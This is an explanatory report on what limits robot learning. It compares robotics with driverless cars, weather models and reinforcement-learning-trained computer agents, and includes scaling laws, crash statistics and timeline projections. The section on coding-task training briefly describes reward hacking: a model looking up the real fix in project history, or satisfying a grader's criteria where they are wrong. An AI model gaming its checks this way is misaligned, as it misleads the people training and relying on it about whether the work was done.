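The same approach could in principle close Goldberg's gap. Collecting 100,000 years of data in ten years would take about 30,000 robots working eight hours a day. But 30,000 parcel sorters would mostly record the same thing, and robots designed only to move parcels would never learn how to open them. The approach therefore needs many kinds of useful robot, each with its own engineering. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has an interest in this argument, but Ambi is also a working example of the approach.

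The best-known reply to the proposal is an earlier essay, "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Rich Sutton. Sutton argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while but then holds progress back. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that could use more computing power eventually did better. By this reasoning, such methods will also overtake Ambi's grasp planners and geometric models, as they overtook hand-written chess strategies. Vedder thinks this is already happening in robotics.

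In games, though, a program can play millions of matches against itself, so with enough computing power it can generate all the experience it needs. A robot can generate experience this way only where the simulator is good enough. Sutton's examples show that learned methods outperform hand-built knowledge once experience is plentiful, but Goldberg proposes a way to get that experience. A company could use hand-written grasp planning for five years, collect the data, and then replace the planner with a learned policy.

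Sutton and Goldberg may largely agree on where the experience should come from. According to eWeek's *Watch Once, Learn Fast*, Sutton argued in August 2026 that AI's next leap will come from agents that keep learning from the world they operate in, not from more human-made data. Goldberg's working robots could learn this way. The two still disagree about whether the engineered parts should stay once the data is available. Astra's results so far favor keeping some of them, since conventional programs still turn its decisions into joint movements.

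### The slow work of testing

Even a good new method takes a long time to test on a real robot. West writes in *The data layer tax for robot learning* that a small real-world evaluation takes hours or days, so teams often rely on indirect measures, such as how smooth the recorded movements are. Teams can use these to identify a bad recording, but not to determine whether it would lead to a worse policy. West's company, Rerun, sells tools for handling robot data, but Cowling's trials also suggest that indirect measures are unreliable, since the policy with the lowest error hardly ever succeeded.

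Confirming that a new learning method works better can take hundreds of trials. If a new method raises success on a task from 90% to 95%, it halves the failures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers need about 430 trials of each method, old and new, or 860 in all. XDOF runs 480 trials a day on six robot stations, so this would take nearly two days for one task and about a month for all 16 of its tasks.

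Many robotics papers use fewer than 30 attempts per method, but even with 30, the two success rates would usually be too close to tell apart. A researcher could easily discard a method that halves failures or adopt one that doesn't help. Simulated tests help rank policies, but the final check still has to be done on a robot.

The same delay affects companies that adapt existing models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a common cycle among its customers, who train a model on demonstrations, try it on the robot, and choose what to record next based on where it failed. One start-up, Almond, spent four days on this cycle to get a robot to smooth the edges of metal spacers. Each round depends on a physical test, so faster testing would speed up both the search for better methods and the choice of better data.

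## What do driving and weather forecasting, where sensor data is plentiful, show?

Plentiful data has helped both fields advance considerably, but the amount of data explains only part of their success. If a shortage of recordings is what limits robots, fields without that shortage should be largely solved. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that have far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers, and AI weather models now often beat conventional ones. But Tesla has far more driving data than Waymo and operates far less without a driver, and Waymo's cars still drive into freeway roadworks.

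### Half a million hours of driving

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested whether Waymo's driving models improve with scale as language models do. They used about 500,000 hours of driving, nearly twice GEN-0's total, recorded while trained staff drove Waymo's cars by hand. Other software first converts the sensor readings into the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights, and each road user's position and speed. The models receive this data rather than camera images. From five seconds of it, a model predicts how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

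The team trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. As model size, data and computing power grew together, prediction error fell roughly as a power law. For each computing budget C, the team also found the best model size N and the best number of training examples D:

N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Waymo's team describes model size as growing 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, meaning that its exponent is 1.5 times as large. A company that doubles its driving data should make its model about 2.7 times as large, and training it then takes nearly five times the computing power.

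The ratio describes only how computing power and data should grow, so it doesn't show that driving needs computing power more than data. For the same amount of computing, the best driving model is about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Since computing is roughly model size multiplied by data, the driving model must train on about 50 times as much data. The team suspects this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many recordings to learn the less common situations. Small models also suit a car, which has to react quickly using its own computer.

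Waymo can easily get more recordings. The dataset covers 5.6 million miles, a distance Waymo's driverless cars cover in about ten days at their average of 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Those miles aren't a direct replacement, though, because Baniodeh and colleagues used only human driving for quality reasons.

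The models trained with more computing power also failed less often in simulated driving, where some of the other road users reacted to them. A 30-second test counted as a failure if the car collided or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Waymo's team cautions that it tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law. In Cowling's robot-arm trials, prediction error was misleading when comparing different types of model. Waymo's team changed only the scale of a single type, and in that kind of comparison lower prediction error is most likely to go with better performance.

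The improvement was already slowing at the largest budgets. The team's main explanations are the limited dataset, the overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of each scene. More driving data would help with the first two but not the third, because the description reduces a police officer to a moving box and omits the officer's hand signals.

### Tesla's miles and Waymo's

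Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars. More than a million of them have Full Self-Driving, a system that steers but requires the driver to pay attention. They had driven over 10 billion miles with it by May 2026, according to Carscoops. In November, Sina Auto's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里* (2026) relayed Tesla's larger figure of 27.5 billion kilometres (about 17 billion miles) with driver assistance, which may be defined more broadly. That distance is more than 60 times what Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of June.

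Yet Waymo drives far more than Tesla without a human driver. Tesla's driverless taxis covered 558,000 miles in their best week up to late October, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average in the spring. Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in October the company promised this would change the following year, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has made similar promises before.

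Waymo and Tesla differ in much more than data. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and uses detailed maps of a limited number of cities. Tesla relies mainly on cameras and wants its customers' cars to drive themselves almost anywhere, which is a harder problem. So the comparison can't show how much Tesla's data helps, but it is evidence against the idea that the company with the most miles of driving data will have the best self-driving system.

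Supervised miles also don't show what the car would have done if a person hadn't taken over. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit", and argues that a system matures only when it has sole responsibility for driving. Waymo is describing a competitor's strategy, but robot policies have the same problem when they learn only from skilled demonstrations and never from their own mistakes.

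Tesla's data may be starting to help. By July 2026 its taxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles in total, according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By October they were driving more than that each week. In December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, a total that took Waymo ten years to reach. But Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla didn't make clear whether it was counting supervised trips. Tesla also started later, with better chips and learning methods than Waymo had in its first decade, so data is only one possible reason for its faster growth.

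### City streets and freeways

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77 per million miles, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Over the distance its cars drove, that is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95% lower.

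Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the federal government, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results. The figure for human drivers involves more judgement, because Waymo raised it to allow for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police and adjusted it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though the difference was smaller than in Waymo's own results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four cities. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although its rate in Austin was higher than human drivers'.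 The institute counted a different kind of crash over earlier years, so its result doesn't contradict Waymo's.

The human figure in Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where the company has had more trouble. On November 5, 2026, three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all the areas where it offered them, five of 13 by Aguilar Prieto's count (*Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents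 caused no injuries or collisions.

A simple lack of recordings probably doesn't explain this. The dataset in the 2025 scaling study already included freeways, construction zones and road closures. Similar incidents had happened in May, and Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 cars in June and later changed their software. So the company had examples of the problem and had tried to fix it, but its cars still drove into a closure five months later. Each closure has its own arrangement of cones, signs and vehicles, and the car's stored map is wrong there. Waymo hasn't published enough to show whether its models needed more examples or a different way of using them.

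### A billion miles for a hundred examples

Suppose something dangerous happens once in every ten million miles, and engineers want to record it a hundred times. On average, that takes

100 × 10,000,000 = 1 billion miles

Waymo's driverless fleet would need about five years to drive a billion miles at its rate of 3.9 million miles a week. The table shows how often the event should occur in each collection of miles.

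| Miles | Distance | Expected examples |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's 2025 scaling dataset | 5.6 million | 0.6 |
| A year of driverless Tesla taxis at October's best rate | 29 million | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless miles through June 2026 | 271 million | 27 |
| Tesla's miles with driver assistance | 17 billion | 1,700 |

Even half a million hours of driving would have a 57% chance (e^−0.56) of not containing the event. A model trained on recordings without it could predict ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still fail to respond correctly when the event occurred.

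One such event might not matter much, but there are many kinds. If a thousand different events each happen once in ten million miles, a car meets one every 10,000 miles on average, which is less than a year's driving for many people. Waymo's fleet would meet about 390 a week. The company would have plenty of recordings of unusual events but very few of any particular kind, and its cars would still have to handle each kind correctly the first time they met it.

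Tesla's 17 billion miles are an advantage here, provided that its software detects and saves the unusual moments. Choosing which data to keep can matter more than driving more miles. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which increasing the share of rare situations brought significant gains.

Waymo also creates rare events in simulation, where its cars have driven tens of billions of miles. It found that replaying recordings wasn't enough, because the other cars in a recording don't react when the driverless car brakes. In its newer simulations the other cars do react, so Waymo can turn one dangerous lane change into thousands of versions with different outcomes. Simulation works better for cars than it would for robot hands, since a simulated car mostly has to avoid touching things.

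### How weather forecasters got their data

Weather services have collected measurements for decades from ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. The raw measurements would be awkward to train on, because they cover some places densely and others hardly at all, and the instruments keep changing. Forecasters turn them into a consistent record with a physical model of the atmosphere, in a repeated cycle called data assimilation:

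1. The physical model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, everywhere on a grid covering the planet.
2. A program compares the prediction with the new measurements.
3. It moves the prediction towards the measurements, by more where the measurements are more reliable.
4. The corrected map becomes the starting point for the next prediction.

For one temperature at one place, step 3 is

corrected value = f + K(m − f), with K = σf² / (σf² + σm²)

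where f is the forecast, m is the measurement, and σf and σm are their typical errors. If the model predicts 20°C with a typical error of 2°, and a thermometer reads 17°C with a typical error of 1°, then K is 0.8 and the corrected value is 17.6°C. The real calculation does this for millions of values together, so a balloon's reading can also correct the wind some distance away.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts ran one version of this system over its archive of measurements to produce ERA5, an hourly record of the whole atmosphere going back to 1940. ERA5 includes estimates for places where nobody measured anything, so a model trained on it learns partly from instrument data and partly from the physics used to fill the gaps.

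GraphCast, which Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), trained on 39 years of this record. It takes the weather now and six hours ago, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and feeds its predictions back in to reach ten days. It beat the European Centre's best single conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. It still needs the physical model to help produce the corrected map of today's weather that it starts from.

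GraphCast's 39-year weather record covers about 342,000 hours. That is more than GEN-0's 270,000 hours of recordings but less than GEN-1's half a million, so by hours, weather doesn't have more data than robotics. The weather record, however, contains more at each moment, with 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe, or some 236 million numbers at a time. Though neighbouring points are similar, the record still shows storms, calm, summer and winter in different places at once, while an hour of robot video usually shows one table.

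Hurricanes are a harder test because there are so few of them. Google DeepMind said the training data for its 2025 tropical cyclone model included the global weather record and nearly 5,000 past storms. The company reported that, in its own tests, the model's five-day forecasts were on average 140 km closer to the storms' true positions than the European Centre's main set of conventional forecasts.

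Much of that skill probably comes from data on ordinary weather, because the surrounding winds steer a hurricane and the global record covers those winds well. A storm's strength is harder to learn from that record, since it depends on details near the core that ERA5's grid is too coarse to show. A model can therefore do well on a rare event if common data contains most of what drives the event.

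### What carries over to robot hands

Roboticists can't easily build an equivalent of the weather record. Forecasters around the world study one atmosphere and can train on the same history, and data from 1985 is still useful because the same physical laws apply. Robot companies keep much of their data to themselves, and a recording becomes less useful when the gripper or camera changes. A robot counterpart to ERA5 would need a physical model accurate enough to estimate forces and friction that nobody measured. World Labs' reconstructed scenes are a step in that direction, but simulators aren't yet accurate enough to fill in most of the missing measurements.

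Weather forecasts are also easier to test than robot policies. Forecasters can check every forecast against the same observed weather, while each new robot policy needs its own trials. And a bad forecast doesn't change the weather, whereas a robot that knocks over a cup has to deal with the result.

Driving is closer to manipulation in this respect, and some of its lessons should carry over. Models improve with scale, and machines can record data as they work, which is why Goldberg uses Waymo as an example. Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out those of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of this data were as useful for training as two to three miles of demonstrations, so observing others can replace a good deal of demonstration data. Video of people offers robots something similar, though other cars move much more like a Waymo than human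 hands move like robot grippers.

Driving's biggest advantage over robotics is that people already operate the machine. A person driving a Waymo produces the kind of movement its model has to learn, but people wash dishes through robot arms only when someone pays them to. Another advantage is that a driver has a limited set of possible actions at any moment, while a robot has countless possible movements, as the investor Sandesh Patnam points out in Smart Industry's *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment just yet*. Steering and speed cover most of what a car does, but *EgoScale*'s robot hand alone has 22 joints.

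Rare events will cause problems for robots too, though often less serious ones. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million packages, so a type of package that appears once in ten million would have come up about ten times. The 134,806 trajectories that Allshire's team recorded would probably include nothing that rare. A sorting machine can drop an odd parcel or call for help, so customers can use it long before it has handled every kind of parcel. A robot that carries hot pans around a family kitchen would need to meet a safety standard much closer to a driverless car's.

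## Is data also the limit for AI agents that work on computers?

A shortage of human-written text no longer seems to be the main limit on general-purpose AI agents that write code, browse websites and fill in spreadsheets. These agents can practise on tasks that a program scores, so developers can turn computing power into new training data far more easily than roboticists can. Developers now lack good tasks for the agents to practise on, especially long projects and work whose quality is hard to judge.

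### How much text is there?

The general claim that AI is running out of data is mostly about text. The best-known estimate is from Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), which puts the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The researchers started with the roughly 510 trillion tokens on web pages that search engines index. They judged 10 to 40% of this text good enough for training, then multiplied that amount by up to five because models can usefully train on the same text several times.

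The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a training set grows thirtyfold, to 300 trillion tokens, in just under four years. So the team's median forecast was that developers would be using the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

In an earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, high-quality text would run out by 2024, based on a stock of only about 10 trillion tokens. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating some text during training does little harm. These findings made the usable stock many times larger, even without new text.

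In 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of the worry that training data will run out, calling text from the web the "fossil fuel" of model training. Vedder explains that web text worked so well because, once duplicates were removed, almost every new page contained something the model hadn't seen. Elon Musk later claimed that AI had already exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes that framing.

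The forecast period has now begun, and developers still want text. AI companies have been buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million, and booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. Text is much scarcer in some languages than in English. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*).

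Developers have also learned to choose text better. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth as much computing as Grok 4, and the tests were fairly easy, so the ratio may differ for leading models.

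### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton argue that no amount of human data would be enough, because existing text doesn't contain new theorems or technologies. An agent that had learned to reason from the writings of 300 years ago would think about physics in Newton's terms, and would need experiments to go further.

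"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Training data generated by a fixed method soon becomes too easy for an improving agent, but the data from its own attempts changes as it gets better. The paper's main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with software that checks proofs.

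Silver and Sutton also want the scores to be based on the consequences of an agent's actions. For example, an expert who judges a cake by reading the recipe may underrate a good idea that someone who eats the cake could reward.

Silver and Sutton now both have a financial stake in the thesis. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its first funding round at around a billion dollars. Sutton has started a lab to build AI that learns in real time (Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Today's computer agents follow their proposal only in part. They learn from their own attempts, but at tasks that people design, and these usually last hours rather than the months or years that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

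### One coding task, from prompt to reward

Suppose a hotel-booking program charges for an extra night whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. A typical training task built around this bug would work as follows:

1. An engineer takes a copy of the program from just before its programmers fixed the bug. With it come automatic tests, some of which fail because of the bug. The others pass, and have to keep passing.
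2. The model receives a prompt that describes the problem. It can open files, edit them and run commands.
3. The training program starts a group of identical copies, say 64, and the model attempts the task once in each. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
4. A grader runs the tests. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Suppose 16 of the 64 succeed.
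5. The training program subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each result. Successful attempts end up with +0.75 and failed ones with −0.25. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely.

Nobody has to show the model how to fix the bug. But if all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Task builders therefore want a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance (1 − 0.98^64) of including at least one success. At 0.01%, the chance is less than 1%.

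Human-written text still matters because a model that had never read any code would almost never fix a bug by chance, so reinforcement learning would have almost no successes to reinforce. Pretraining on text gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds, and reinforcement learning then makes success more common.

### What limits the supply of tasks?

An environment is the software an agent practises in, together with the actions it can take there. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and companies that build environments. They report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website for agents to practise on costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000.

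Labs are willing to pay for environments. Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year, according to a 2025 report in The Information that Barber and Denain cite. Investors put $40 million into Bespoke Labs, a start-up in this market, in 2026 (Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

Quality is harder to buy. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work. Some worried that contractors were using language models to write the tasks. Many of the copied websites are too buggy to use for training.

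Reliable scoring takes many rounds of correction, because models find ways to pass without doing the work. In the booking example, the project's later history contains the real fix. If the engineer forgets to remove that history, the model can look up the fix, and training will strengthen the habit of looking up answers. The same danger arises when a simulated robot lifts a box by exploiting a fault in the simulator's physics.

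The cost of computing is another reason to want good tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate it from the price that xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $480

If developers use a task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to save money by buying a $100 task. They run a company that sells environments, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion, and it holds only if expensive tasks teach the model much more than cheap ones. Still, by this arithmetic, a bad task wastes far more than its purchase price.

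At the same price, 300 trillion tokens of attempts, equal to Epoch's estimate of the whole stock of usable text, would cost $4.5 billion. That is about a quarter of what OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Tokens themselves are therefore no longer scarce. But 64 attempts at the same bug largely repeat one another, and each ends in a single score, so a model learns much less from them than from the same amount of varied text. Developers need more tasks to get that variety.

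### What agents' progress in 2026 shows

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well coding agents do the work the company's researchers give them. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026)).

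These are OpenAI's estimates of its own product, and the company cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. If researchers learned to stop giving agents the tasks they fail at, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved. Researchers may also have begun to hand over harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

Even so, new public text can't explain much of a doubling in seven months, because Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the web grows by no more than 10% a year. Larger models, better tools and privately bought data may all have contributed, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects. Practice in reinforcement-learning environments is a likely cause too, since Vedder reports that most training computation now takes place there.

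In November, a long-running Stanford study of AI concluded that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*. That may be right about adding more text, but it poorly describes computer agents, which improved quickly in the year Epoch's forecast period began. Human-written text, like robot data, can be scarce without being what limits progress.

Success still varies widely with the type of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. A program can test that code for speed and correct output, so automatic checks are not enough to make a task easy.

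### Why robots can't practise in the same way

The method depends on features of computers that robots mostly lack. In the table, the cost of a failed coding attempt comes from Erdil and colleagues' figures, and the robot's speed is based on XDOF's testing rate.

| | Coding agent | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The computer loads a fresh copy | Someone puts the objects back, if that is possible |
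| Speed | 64 attempts can run at once | 64 attempts take one station most of a day |
| Cost of failure | About $7.50 of computing | Staff time, and sometimes a broken object or robot |
| Scoring | A program runs the tests | A person or another model judges the result |

Resets and scoring are probably the most serious differences, because buying more robots solves neither. Roboticists at the University of Southern California note that rewards usually come from a simulator, which has information a real robot can't get. For example, a simulator stores the exact position of a cup, while a real robot has to use its cameras to work out whether the cup is on the shelf. Physical Intelligence's RECAP uses human judgements and a second model instead, which makes practice on real robots possible but slow.

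Simulation gives robots most of the advantages in the left-hand column, but its physics contains errors. Computer agents have a milder version of that problem. The booking program in the training task is the real program, so a fix that works there will also work outside the task. A copy of Slack or a shopping site is only an approximation, and agents can't always practise on the original. Amazon, for instance, has blocked most AI agents from its site, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a real customer.

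### Where agents still lack practice

Training agents on long projects is expensive. If computing costs grow in proportion to length, a project a hundred times as long as the task in Erdil and colleagues' example would cost $48,000 for one group of 64 attempts. The training program would get only 64 scores, and little information about which of thousands of decisions affected them. Someone also has to design the project and make sure that an agent can't cheat at any point.

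Length may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. If a six-hour task were just two three-hour tasks in a row, an agent that completed 46% of the shorter tasks would complete about 21% (0.46²) of the longer ones. OpenAI's agents completed 35%. The higher rate may reflect more careful selection of the longer tasks, but agents may also be catching some of their own mistakes. Developers can also score parts of a project separately, although good work in the first month doesn't guarantee a good final result.

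The problem is harder to solve for work whose quality is hard to check. Many fixes would pass the booking program's tests, but some would leave code that the next programmer can't follow. A researcher at a smaller lab told Barber and Denain that tests miss such differences in design. Developers can have another model score the code against written criteria, but the agent then learns to satisfy the criteria even where they are wrong. Silver and Sutton expect that scoring work on a person's judgement, before seeing its results, will limit what agents can learn.

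Their alternative is to score agents by real results, such as a company's profits or a student's exam marks. Those results can take months to arrive, other events affect them, and nobody can rerun the same school year 64 times. An agent trained this way loses most of the advantages in the table and has to gather experience in real time, much as a robot does.

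## What would each answer imply for when capable systems arrive?

If data is the limit, robots that can attempt most everyday tasks on request would arrive between 2028 and 2035, according to a simple projection. If computing power is the limit, they could arrive sooner, because the largest AI companies already have enough chips for training. If learning methods are the limit, the date is much harder to predict, although AI that helps with research could bring it forward. In all three cases, computer agents should arrive before robots for most kinds of work.

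### From a stock of data to a date

Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot and chairman of Maniformer, estimated at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that robots may need around 100 million hours of data to have their "ChatGPT moment". Dong reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年* that Yao meant a robot that works out of the box, understands open-ended instructions and completes common tasks 70 to 80% of the time. The 100 million hours is an informed guess, because Yao sells data and no published scaling experiment has used even a hundredth of that amount.

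If the stock of data doubles at regular intervals, the wait is

t = T × log2(H/S)

where T is the doubling time, H is the number of hours needed and S is the number available now.

1. Maniformer had a million hours by September 2026, so H/S is 100.
2. Log2(100) is 6.6, which is the number of doublings needed.
3. At one doubling every six months, the wait is 3.3 years, until early 2030. At one a year, it is 6.6 years, until 2033.
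4. If collection never speeds up and continues at Generalist AI's 2025 rate of 10,000 hours a week, the remaining 99 million hours take 9,900 weeks, or 190 years.

The table repeats this for Goldberg's 877 million hours and adds two variations. In the first, only a fifth of the recordings are usable, which is about the highest share that the disappointed buyer in Yao's account could use. In the second, a better method needs only a tenth as much data.

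| Hours needed | Doubling every six months | Doubling every year | 10,000 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 190 years |
| 100 million, a fifth of data usable | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 960 years |
| 10 million, with a better method | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| 877 million | 4.9 years | 9.8 years | 1,680 years |
| 877 million, a fifth of data usable | 6.0 years | 12.1 years | 8,400 years |
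| 88 million, with a better method | 3.2 years | 6.5 years | 170 years |

How data collection grows affects the wait far more than the size of the target does. If collection doubles steadily, Goldberg's much larger target adds at most about three years, and unusable data adds a little over two. Unusable data makes the wait five times as long if the collection rate stays constant.

Generalist AI's stock of data grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to just over 500,000 in April 2026. This fits either assumption, because the stock could be nearly doubling every five months or growing by a little over 10,000 hours a week. Projecting from these figures gives a date of 2030 if growth is exponential and one in the 23rd century if it is linear.

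Video of people is arriving much faster than that. If Figure's Index kept collecting at October's rate, it alone would take in 100 million hours in 2.3 years. If four fifths of the footage were useless, collecting 100 million usable hours would take nearly 12 years. Recordings of robots with their motion commands, the only kind Goldberg counts, have much further to go. Growing from about three years' worth to 100,000 years' worth takes 15 doublings, which would take 7.5 years if the total doubled every six months and 15 if it doubled every year.

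Yao expects the ChatGPT moment in two years. Maniformer's million hours of data would have to double every 3.6 months to reach 100 million by then.

### If data sets the pace

Money would then greatly affect when capable systems arrive. At Figure's price of roughly $10 an hour, 100 million hours of raw video costs about $1 billion. If a fifth of the video is usable, getting 100 million usable hours costs about $5 billion. Investors could afford that. Peng reports that Chinese companies building robots and other AI with a body raised 93.5 billion yuan, about $13 billion, in the first half of 2026.

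If the data has to come from robots, the number of robots at work also matters. A robot that records eight hours a day produces 2,920 hours a year, so about 34,000 robots could record 100 million hours in a year. Factories are already building humanoids on that scale, although the counts disagree. Synced cites an industry report that Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot* (2026) gives a research firm's estimate of 16,500 worldwide in the third quarter. Even at the lower count, about half a year's production would supply the 34,000 robots.

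But most of these robots don't yet do varied work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an October article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the humanoids deployed by the American company Agility Robotics handle only simple tasks such as moving bins. Like Ambi's parcel sorters, these humanoids add many hours of data but little variety.

Companies that found useful work for their robots would gain a lead, because data from every shift would improve the next model. At the Shanghai forum, Ma Yecheng of Dyna Robotics said data from deployed robots is the most valuable kind, especially recordings of a robot making a mistake, recovering and finishing the job. Competitors can't easily buy such recordings or get equivalent data by filming people.

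If real-world sensor data is the limit, China is best placed to take the lead, since its companies made nearly 90% of the humanoids shipped in 2025. Semafor's *robots get closer to handling unpredictability* reports that the United States banned new foreign humanoids and four-legged robots in July 2026, although few American-made ones exist and many American researchers rely on Chinese machines. The ban may protect American manufacturers, but it would also slow the collection of data they need to train their models.

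The lead might not last, though. Tesla has far more miles of driving data than Waymo but operates far less without a driver. Levine said in an interview reported by Synced that no organisation can build a true foundation model for robots from one line of business alone, and that companies will have to share data. Models are also getting better at adapting to different robots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 can adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. A newcomer with few robots could therefore make better use of data from other people's robots.

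### If chips set the pace

If someone collected the 100 million hours tomorrow, training an 8-billion-parameter model on them once, using the smaller images in the RoboJEPA example, would cost about $54 million. Training a 50-billion-parameter model using the sharper images would cost about $1.35 billion and take 6.5 × 10^26 operations, only 1.3 times as many as xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025.

The largest AI companies could therefore do the training now, but a robotics start-up would struggle to pay for it. If compute were the limit, capable robots would arrive when one of those companies decided to use its chips to train robots instead of language models, and companies with data centres would lead rather than companies with robots.

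If the limit is the chips on the robot, capable systems could take longer to arrive. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter world-action model, needs roughly 20 times the computing power of NVIDIA's best robot computer. If robot computers doubled in speed every two years, closing the gap would take nearly nine years. Developers can avoid the wait by splitting the work between the robot and a data centre, or by finding a smaller model that works as well.

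### If methods set the pace

Levine argues in the same interview that robotics hasn't yet reached the stage language models reached between GPT-4 and GPT-5, when developers knew what to scale up. Researchers are still looking for the right combination of technique and data, and nobody can use a doubling time to predict when they'll find it. If that's correct, the table above may list hours of the wrong kind of data.

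Faster research would help find the right answer. In 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, placed staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

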